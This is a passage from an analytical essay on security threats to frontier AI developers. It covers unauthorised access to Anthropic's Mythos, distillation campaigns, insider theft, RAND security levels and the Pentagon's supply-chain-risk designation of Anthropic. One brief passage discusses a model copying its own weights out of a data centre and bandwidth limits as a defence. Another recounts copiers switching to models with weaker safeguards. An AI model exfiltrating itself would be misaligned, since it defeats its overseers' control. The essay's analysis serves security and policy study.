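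The announcement had described Mythos as dangerous, which may have drawn the group in, and the timing fits. Warning that a model can break into every major operating system also publicizes its abilities, and people who collect access to unreleased models would presumably want the one that the public wasn't allowed to have.

But the group was already hunting for unreleased models. One member said it had access to others from Anthropic too, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. The group reportedly used Mythos to build simple websites, which doesn't require its hacking abilities, though members who wanted to keep their access would have had good reason to avoid hacking with it. They described their motive as curiosity. They also had an unusual opportunity, because they knew how Anthropic named its models and had some help from inside a contractor.

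Exclusivity and an easy way in most likely attracted the group, and the talk of danger probably made Mythos a more exciting find. None of this depended on people thinking of Anthropic as the safest developer. A less trusted company that announced an equally powerful model and restricted it in the same way would have been just as attractive a target. About a week later, OpenAI released its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and a similar group would have had much the same reason to look for it.

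Anthropic's caution may still have contributed indirectly. If the company had sold Mythos to everyone, nobody would have needed to get access without permission. Any developer that withholds a dangerous model gives outsiders a reason to seek it out, but releasing the model would also give it to people with far worse intentions than building websites.

### Break-ins and insiders elsewhere

OpenAI had a more serious intrusion three years earlier. In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public did not know until the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. Executives had not announced the breach because no customer data was stolen, and had not told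 the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

In October 2024, OpenAI reported that a group it suspected of operating from China had emailed malicious software to OpenAI employees, and said the attempt had failed. This looks like an attempt by a state actor to get into a frontier developer. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at Mixpanel, a company it used to analyse web traffic, had taken the names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers. This was probably an attack on Mixpanel, with OpenAI's customers among those affected.

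In the most alarming case, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, in October 2026, and prosecutors charged him with planting an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI dismissed him, according to SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). A court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). He was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company.

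If the allegations are true, the engineer was interested in OpenAI's dealings with one government, and perhaps in helping a new competitor. OpenAI had those dealings because it was a leading AI company. Its reputation for safety, which was weaker than Anthropic's, doesn't seem to have mattered.

Five people told Reuters that staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees thought that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get hold of sensitive information fairly easily. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work separately, with restricted access, and that the shared code does not contain model weights. Its spokeswoman called OpenAI one of the most targeted organisations in the world. She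 had a reason to emphasise the attackers, because she was answering criticism of the company's defences. Anthropic has a similar reason when it publishes its own numbers.

The other two developers have also had problems with insiders. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for taking AI secrets to two Chinese companies, a case mentioned in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about Grok before leaving for a job at OpenAI. An accusation like xAI's, involving a departing employee and a commercial rival, would be unsurprising at any technology company.

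Google is especially hard to compare with the others. It runs email, advertising and cloud services for billions of people, and most attempts to break into it have nothing to do with Gemini. In 2025, for example, criminals got into a Google database of contact details for small businesses. Counting every attack would make Google look like a far more frequent target than Anthropic, but counting only those aimed at its AI work would require knowing what the intruders wanted.

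### Does the record point to reputation or capability?

The clearest evidence that Claude was copied for its capability is how quickly MiniMax switched to a new model. MiniMax was still collecting Claude's answers when Anthropic released a new version, and within 24 hours it had redirected nearly half its traffic to that version. Switching makes sense for a company that wants the best training data, but someone who wanted to harm the "safest" developer would have had no particular reason to do it.

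Copying also increased while Anthropic's safety index score hardly changed. Between Anthropic's February and September reports, DeepSeek's count rose from about 150,000 exchanges to 12.1 million, and Moonshot's from 3.4 million to 23 million. Anthropic had released stronger models in the meantime. It was also improving its detection systems that year, so part of the rise may be due to better detection. The index is only a rough guide to what Chinese companies think of Anthropic.

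If attackers target whichever developer has the best model, they should also have targeted other developers when those were ahead. DeepSeek's first widely publicised target was OpenAI, which it copied from in 2024 and early 2025. At the time, OpenAI was best known for the kind of reasoning model DeepSeek was trying to build, and Anthropic already had a reputation for safety. The agencies say DeepSeek's campaign also covered Claude, but they don't give enough detail to show how its focus shifted between developers.

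The most useful comparison is between Anthropic and OpenAI, because their models are similarly capable and Anthropic has the stronger reputation for safety. The agencies' count of six companies to five shows no substantial difference in how many companies were interested, but the volume of requests could still differ greatly. Alibaba, for example, may have sent Claude ten times as many requests as it sent GPT-5, or the reverse. No one can tell unless OpenAI publishes its own figures.

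The four developers appear in the same order in the agencies' list as in the safety index, from Anthropic down to xAI. That is probably also close to the order in which programmers would have ranked their models for software work, which Anthropic and the agencies both list among the abilities the copiers wanted. With only four companies, and safety and capability so closely aligned among them, the match is poor evidence that either a reputation for safety or coding ability attracted the copiers.

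What the attackers took also suggests that they were interested in the developers' technical capabilities. The agencies concluded that Chinese companies tried to copy the best features of each American model. The hacker who entered OpenAI's forum took technical details. Nobody in these cases is known to have stolen and published internal emails to expose a developer as a hypocrite, as a hacker motivated by Anthropic's reputation might do.

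Rivals could conceivably want to copy a model's good behaviour too. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and a reliable, even-handed model is useful for that. This would link safety to theft more directly, since the work that made Claude trustworthy would also have made its answers more valuable. But any strong model can grade answers, and Anthropic gives no sign that DeepSeek chose Claude for its character.

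In at least one case, safety measures seem to have driven an attacker away. Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but Fable's safeguards against dangerous requests kept spoiling the results. Anthropic says that Zhipu's staff gave up and moved to another American developer's leading model and the older Claude Opus 4.6 because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. They used Opus mainly to grade the other model's answers. Anthropic benefits from this account, and the other developer might describe it differently. If the account is accurate, Anthropic's safeguards protected Fable and displaced most of the copying onto a rival's model.

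Distillation is a poor test of whether people attack a company out of resentment, because attackers choose which models to copy for their capabilities. The campaigns can show that companies looking for capability didn't single out Anthropic, but activists, hostile politicians and spies with political motives may choose their targets differently.

### Why more reported attacks may not mean more attacks

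Anthropic would appear to be attacked more than OpenAI even if both suffered the same attacks, because it discloses more. It publishes unusually detailed accounts of attacks on its models, including the names of companies and the number of exchanges. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its 2023 intrusion more than a year after it happened, and only once journalists had found out.

Differences in detection and disclosure could make one developer appear to be attacked far more often than another, even if both are attacked equally often. Suppose thieves attack two developers 100 times each. One detects 60 of the attacks and discloses 80% of those, so the public hears of 48. The other detects 40 and discloses 20%, so the public hears of 8. The first appears to have been attacked six times as often. These percentages are invented, but the real ones could easily be as far apart.

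Anthropic may publish more because it takes safety seriously, since other developers and governments can use what it learns. Publishing also helps its case for a policy it has long supported. In a February post, the company argued that distillation strengthens the case for American controls on exporting advanced chips to China, and that argument is stronger when the attacks appear larger. That interest is no reason to think the figures are false, particularly since three government agencies reached similar conclusions, though the agencies may have relied partly on what the companies told them.

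What counts as an attack also depends on the developer's rules. Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, even through foreign subsidiaries, so they can use it only by hiding who owns them. A developer with looser rules might have served some of the same customers openly and recorded no fraudulent accounts for them.

It is also unclear how much the copiers gained. As Just Security notes, outsiders can't easily measure how far distillation improves a model, and the benefit depends on what the copier does with the data. Alibaba may have gained less from 151 million exchanges than another copier did from a few thousand well-chosen examples.

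Successful thefts of weights could be missing from the record. The best-known leaks so far involved Meta and Mistral, neither of which is known for safety. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024, Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked one of its models. These leaks became public because the people responsible shared the files openly. A spy would keep the weights secret, and a developer that hadn't noticed the theft couldn't disclose it.

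This limits what the comparison can show about state actors. A foreign intelligence service could have made Anthropic its main target without appearing in any of these figures. The same is true of OpenAI, Google and xAI, and a developer with weaker monitoring would be less likely to discover that it had been targeted. The comparison does show that companies trying to copy American models were about equally interested in Anthropic and OpenAI, and it gives little reason to think that Anthropic's good reputation attracted them.

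## Could a leading developer keep its models from spies and insiders?

A leading developer can probably keep out ordinary criminals, but none has shown that it could stop a major state that badly wanted its model, or a trusted engineer who decided to steal it. This assessment compares the defences developers describe with those experts consider necessary, because outsiders can't count secret thefts of model weights. The usual standard is a RAND framework (Nevo et al., 2024) based on interviews with 32 people, including government security officials and staff at frontier developers.

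### Five levels of security

RAND's researchers ranked attackers by the skill and resources behind an operation, then defined a security level that would probably stop attackers of each rank. Each level adds protections to those of the level below.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers attacking at random | Two-step logins, regular software updates |
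| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with copies tracked |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Very few people with access to weights; a programme to detect insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated networks for training and research; special hardware that runs a model without exposing its weights |

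Intelligence services appear at both of the top levels, 4 and 5, because their effort varies by target. The most capable states can run standard operations more than 100 times a year, but they save their greatest efforts for a few targets. If public backing convinced a foreign government that one company would decide the future of AI, that company might need level 5 security where level 4 had been enough.

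The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running malicious code, stealing logins, getting around the system that checks logins, and finding a copy that someone forgot to protect. The other five are attacks specific to AI, including distillation; eavesdropping on isolated computers; physical intrusion; attacks through suppliers; and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. Strong defenses against one category can still leave a developer exposed to another. The outsiders who used Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, seem to have had help from someone at a contractor.

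The experts largely agreed about what criminals can do but disagreed about states. Many with national security experience said the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they know of never become public. The experts also generally agreed that insiders were a major risk.

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a developer can make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy, and somebody might notice in that time. The limit does little to protect training methods.

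### What developers promise

Anthropic's main security standard is called ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. To meet it under the 2025 version of its safety policy, Anthropic had to be highly protected against non-state attackers trying to steal model weights, so the standard mostly didn't cover states. Anthropic narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released the first model covered by ASL-3 (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

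Anthropic made its ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by narrowing it just before it took effect, though a narrow promise is better than one the company can't keep. On paper, ASL-3 covers less than RAND's level 3, which includes insiders, but Anthropic's actual defences may be stronger than its standard. The company's published plans include requiring a colleague's approval for access to model weights, making that access temporary, and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

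Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For the second group, it also recommends controls that bind every insider, including the chief executive. But Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations on its own. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders, and to fund "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers. It had launched those research projects by April 2026.

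*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's reasoning as a collective action problem, in which a developer that slowed down to protect its models would fall behind others that didn't. This argument is only partly convincing for security. If a rival is poorly protected, the public gains less from one company's strong defences, but that company still keeps its own lead, which its supporters are counting on. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewritten policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

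Other developers don't promise much more. In September 2025, Google DeepMind recommended RAND's security level 2 for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction and level 4 for those that could automate AI research. It also argued that such measures work only if the whole field adopts them. xAI's August 2025 policy aimed to stop motivated non-state attackers. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required strong controls for its more dangerous models but didn't match them to RAND's levels.

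Outsiders have little evidence about a developer's security beyond what companies disclose and what employees say. AI Lab Watch's near-zero security scores are based on what the companies had disclosed by July 2025. The Reuters investigation of OpenAI relied on employees' accounts, which the company partly disputes. A developer could be much better protected than this evidence suggests, because it has reason to withhold details of its defences that would help attackers.

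### How an engineer took Google's secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on software for the data centres where Google trains its AI models, so he had legitimate access to confidential information about them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until May 2023.

The jury found that Ding had taken trade secrets about Google's own AI chips, its systems for using other companies' chips, and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). Evidence at trial showed that he took more than 2,000 pages. The case did not involve model weights, but what he took could help someone build systems for training models.

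A few weeks after the uploads began, a young Chinese technology company offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent five months in China from October 2022 and met investors there. By May 2023 he had founded his own company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google had a system for detecting suspicious data transfers, recorded its employees' activity and checked whether their login locations matched the buildings they had entered. Ding copied text into a note-taking program and converted it to PDFs before uploading it, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance while Ding was in China, so that he appeared to be at work in the United States.

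Google noticed when Ding uploaded more files on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google learned only around 29 December that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a company. It then locked his laptop, searched his history and found the earlier uploads, just over 19 months after they began. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

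In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence and upheld the trade secret counts. Chhabria had seen no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

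On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. He also has to pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, as Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

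Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (2026) reports that Chhabria found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet it went unnoticed for 19 months at a company with Google's resources, so an insider backed by an intelligence service might never be caught.

In its lawsuit against the engineer who left for OpenAI, xAI also alleged that he sold about $7 million of xAI stock before copying the files and later admitted trying to hide what he had done. If this is true, owning stock did not make him loyal and may have made it easier for him to leave. Nothing in his case or Ding's suggests that either man was interested in his employer's reputation for safety.

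### Does a safety mission make staff more loyal?

Ding and the xAI engineer fit what researchers know about people who steal from their employers. Carnegie Mellon University's insider threat researchers studied American cases of intellectual property theft and found that most of the thieves took something within about a month of leaving, usually for a new job or their own business. Ding started much earlier, but he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

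Spies have more varied motives. In a study for the US Defense Department, Katherine Herbig found that Americans caught spying between 1947 and 2015 had become less likely over time to be motivated by money and more likely to be motivated by loyalty to another country or cause. Personal grievances matter too. In the CIA's journal in 2015, Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers described a typical path in which a vulnerable employee comes under stress and starts behaving in worrying ways, and the employer responds badly.

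A safety mission should reduce theft by employees who take files to a new employer, because people who believe in their company's purpose are less likely to leave. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Good pay and a rising share price could explain much of that difference. Committed staff may also be more willing to report a colleague who seems to be breaking the rules.

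Anthropic's mission could make ideological theft more likely, because people who join for a cause judge their employer by it. If the company took a military contract they opposed, or kept training a model they considered dangerous, some might conclude that the cause required them to betray it. In a roughly similar dispute, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a document about safety preparations with three outside researchers for comment, and that he had earlier upset managers by warning the board about weak protection against foreign spies. OpenAI denied dismissing him for the warnings.

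Someone who wants to expose a company would usually take emails or test results and give them to a journalist or regulator. The leak could badly damage the company's reputation for safety, but the company would keep its lead in capability. Giving the weights to a rival makes sense only to someone who thinks the company shouldn't have a lead at all. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist on the American atomic bomb project, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union in 1944 and later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. A researcher at a dominant AI developer might reason the same way, and a stronger endorsement of that developer would give the researcher more reason to worry.

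A shared cause also makes it easier for a spy to blend in. Safety-minded developers and their supporters have written at length about what they believe, so a spy could easily learn what to say in an interview. Colleagues who assume everyone shares their values may hesitate to suspect one another, and an employee who asks about a project outside his own work can say he is worried about its safety. Any employer with a strong culture has this problem to some extent, and careful limits on access reduce it without requiring anyone to judge a colleague's sincerity.

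A developer can also give unhappy staff a way to raise concerns before they resort to leaking. In March 2026 Anthropic published a policy that expanded the ways employees can report possible breaches of its safety commitments and let them ask informally first. On Shaw and Sellers' account, this should help if managers respond well.

The effect could go either way, and no published study compares the rates of theft or leaking among AI developers or examines what motivated their staff. Research on spies and thieves covers people who got caught, mostly in government and older industries, and companies often handle a suspected leak by quietly dismissing someone. I read the wider research as suggesting that a mission lowers the risk of the most common kind of theft, by people leaving for a better job, but raises a rarer risk that depends on how well the company keeps its promises.

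### What a theft would undo

A thief could take away the time that a longer lead is supposed to give a careful developer. Suppose that a theft erases the lead completely. If the lead is *L* months and the chance of theft is *p*, the expected lead is

*L* × (1 − *p*).

If theft would erase a developer's lead, a six-month lead with a 20% chance of theft is an expected lead of 4.8 months. If an endorsement extends the lead to nine months, the expected lead still grows unless the chance of theft rises to about 47%.

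| Lead | Chance of theft | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20% | 4.8 months |
| 9 months | 20% | 7.2 months |
| 9 months | 35% | 5.9 months |
| 9 months | 47% | 4.8 months |
| 9 months | 60% | 3.6 months |

An increase in the chance of theft from 20% to 47% is large. In the simple model of a profit-seeking thief, where the chance of success is 1 − √(*d*/*V*), a 20% chance corresponds to a defence (*d*) of 64 and a prize (*V*) of 100. If the longer lead raised the prize to 150 and the developer spent nothing more on defence, the chance would rise to about 35%. The prize would have to reach 225 to raise the chance to 47% and cancel the gain from the longer lead. A reputation that raised the prize from 100 to 105 without extending the lead would reduce the developer's expected lead by only about 0.1 months.

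The result is very different for an attacker who almost always succeeds. If a state has a 95% chance of stealing the model, a six-month lead is worth 0.3 months on average and a nine-month lead 0.45. Halving the chance of theft would then help far more than extending the lead by half.

A theft might not erase the whole lead, since the thief may not know how to build the next model. If a theft only halved the lead, the chance of theft would have to reach 80% before the endorsement stopped helping. The effect also depends on who the thief is. A Chinese theft from Anthropic could wipe out Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers but leave its lead over OpenAI unchanged.

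An undetected theft could be worse than having no lead. A developer that believed it was nine months ahead might pause development for six months to study its model, while the thief kept working on a copy. The developer would have given up its advantage to do safety research that the thief had no intention of using.

### Could a company reach the top level?

Anthropic's announcement of its new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), cites RAND's judgment that strong protection against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. Aschenbrenner went further in a 2024 essay series, arguing that only a government could protect the most powerful systems from those states. Governments have classified networks, investigators who can vet staff, and intelligence about foreign services' plans. But RAND's researchers point out that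 several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches, so government control would not guarantee security.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrustworthy AI, gave a reason for more optimism in 2024 when he pointed out that model weights are too large to remove quickly if a developer limits how much data can leave its data centre. He was mainly concerned with models that might copy themselves out, but the same defence works against thieves. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting data flows in this way, so a commercial company can evidently adopt at least part of what RAND recommends.

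These views are easier to reconcile if weights and research ideas are considered separately. Weights are a few very large files that most staff never need to read directly, while research ideas are small and hundreds of people need them to do their jobs. A company might therefore get close to the top level of security for its weights but remain far from it for its ideas. That would stop a terrorist who wanted a finished model, but a state with its own researchers and computers could still catch up by stealing the ideas.

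Strong security also slows research. Level 4 includes delayed review of some work with the weights, a ban on devices near the computers that store them, and audits of the hardware that staff use. Researchers on a fully isolated network would lose easy access to outside software and to many of their colleagues. Customers also expect the model to be available at all hours, which limits how far a company can isolate it.

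Whether stricter security is worth the delay depends on how likely theft is. Suppose it shortens a six-month lead to five, and that theft would erase the lead entirely. If stricter security cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 20%, the expected lead rises from three months to four. If it cuts the chance only from 20% to 10%, the expected lead falls from 4.8 months to 4.5. A company that underestimates the threat from states will therefore think that strong security reduces its expected lead.

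Secrecy also has drawbacks for the company's supporters. Fewer outside researchers could examine the models, and the company might publish less of the safety work that others could use. Strict vetting could exclude many foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the field. Supporters would find it harder to check whether the company still deserved their trust. And if the company needed an intelligence agency's help to protect its weights, the agency would gain some influence over whom the company hired and how it worked.

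## Does a safety reputation invite political pressure or capture?

A government can pressure a developer far more than an intelligence agency could by helping to guard its model weights. In February 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of Claude. When the company refused, officials banned it from federal work and labelled it a national security risk. Anthropic's reputation for safety probably made the dispute more public and bitter. But the company already had that reputation when the Pentagon cleared it for classified work and gave it a large contract, so reputation alone can't explain what happened.

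### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, mostly from undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later offered them Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser rules that allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The rules always barred two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

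The Pentagon accepted the limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while they discussed a new military platform, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs what the administration now calls the Department of War, told his staff to put a clause granting that right in every AI contract.

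Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without people, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The government mainly objected to a company deciding how the military fights. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. No commander would want to make that call during a battle. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports linked this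 to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without its limits on use. The threats were hard to reconcile because the first implied that Claude was dangerous to the military and the second that it was essential.

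Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

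Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close".

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252, a 2010 defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
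| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit (three judges) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: the judges decline to suspend the designation |
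| Main ruling | 27 August: Lin finds the government's actions unlawful | 25 September: the judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |

Lin held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. In a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael complained that the company was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The record did not mention a supply chain risk until the negotiations had become public. Lin also noted that the bans went far beyond protecting military systems, since they covered agencies with no security role.

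She found the technical case weak too. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. But Anthropic can't reach a model once the military has installed it, and the government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect. The government's remaining argument was that it no longer trusted the company.

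The D.C. Circuit had signalled caution in April. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. In their reading, a supplier "manipulates" a product if it controls how the product works in a way that denies the government some function. According to Bot Mutiny, they did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

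To the point that Anthropic can't alter an installed model, the majority replied that the military will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the judges noted Claude had more than once declined government users' requests. The majority's argument is better than Michael's, though the military tests every version before using it. One of those refusals also looks less serious in Lin's account, in which a health agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

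The majority agreed that the Constitution's protection of free speech covers Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. But it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because Anthropic wanted more regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it required deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that whichever company replaced it would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

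The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. By contrast, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, had criticised Lin's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had underestimated the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

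The rulings conflict less than headlines suggested. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and it did not review Trump's order to other agencies. But the two courts disagree about why Hegseth acted.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force in the meantime.

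### What caused the conflict?

The contract terms are the most obvious cause. Hegseth's ultimatum was about a single clause, and he would presumably have left Anthropic alone if Amodei had accepted it. Lin doubted this because the government later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract's terms. Lin's inference seems strained. Officials wrote that argument months later to defend a decision they had already made, whereas the ultimatum shows what they wanted at the time.

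But a disagreement over terms doesn't explain the size of the punishment. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and Amodei had offered to make the switch easy. Hegseth instead tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the military. Public criticism explains this better. Both announcements accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and they came the day after Amodei's public refusal. The timing is weaker evidence than Lin suggests, because Amodei's refusal was also Anthropic's final answer on the contract. The wording of the announcements and of Michael's memorandum is stronger evidence.

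The military's dependence on Claude also raised the stakes. Kapoor (2026) reports in *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic* that Anthropic had been the only AI company cleared for confidential military use. Officials would have had little reason to threaten to invoke the Defense Production Act over a model they could easily do without. Anthropic's capability made it a target here, as it did with the companies that copied Claude.

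Anthropic's safety reputation seems to have contributed to the political pressure indirectly. The company told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded, so the beliefs behind its reputation also led it to refuse. The reputation probably made it harder to back down, since many employees and customers had chosen the company because of it. It also gave officials something to attack, and Hegseth mocked the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism in his announcement. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it has many supporters in AI safety. A less famous company might have refused the same clause and lost only the contract, but there is no such case to compare.

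### How the Pentagon treated other developers

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, which sounded very similar to what Anthropic had asked for. But the contract wording OpenAI published allowed all lawful uses and limited autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clearer ban on deliberately using its models to surveil Americans. xAI had reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard a few days earlier.

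The Pentagon would therefore accept written limits if they left the final decision with the government, which supports the view that the terms mattered. OpenAI also announced a technical "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. If the layer can block requests, it arguably gives OpenAI more practical control over military use than Anthropic's unenforceable contract did. A safeguard that denies the military some function might also make OpenAI a supply chain risk under the D.C. Circuit's broad definition, but the Pentagon chose not to treat the company as one.

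A developer can keep some safeguards and still get government work if it negotiates quietly and leaves officials in charge. In a memorandum, Amodei blamed Anthropic's treatment on its support for AI regulation and its failure to support Trump. He was not a neutral judge, but politics may well have affected how much officials trusted each company.

### What the dispute cost and brought in

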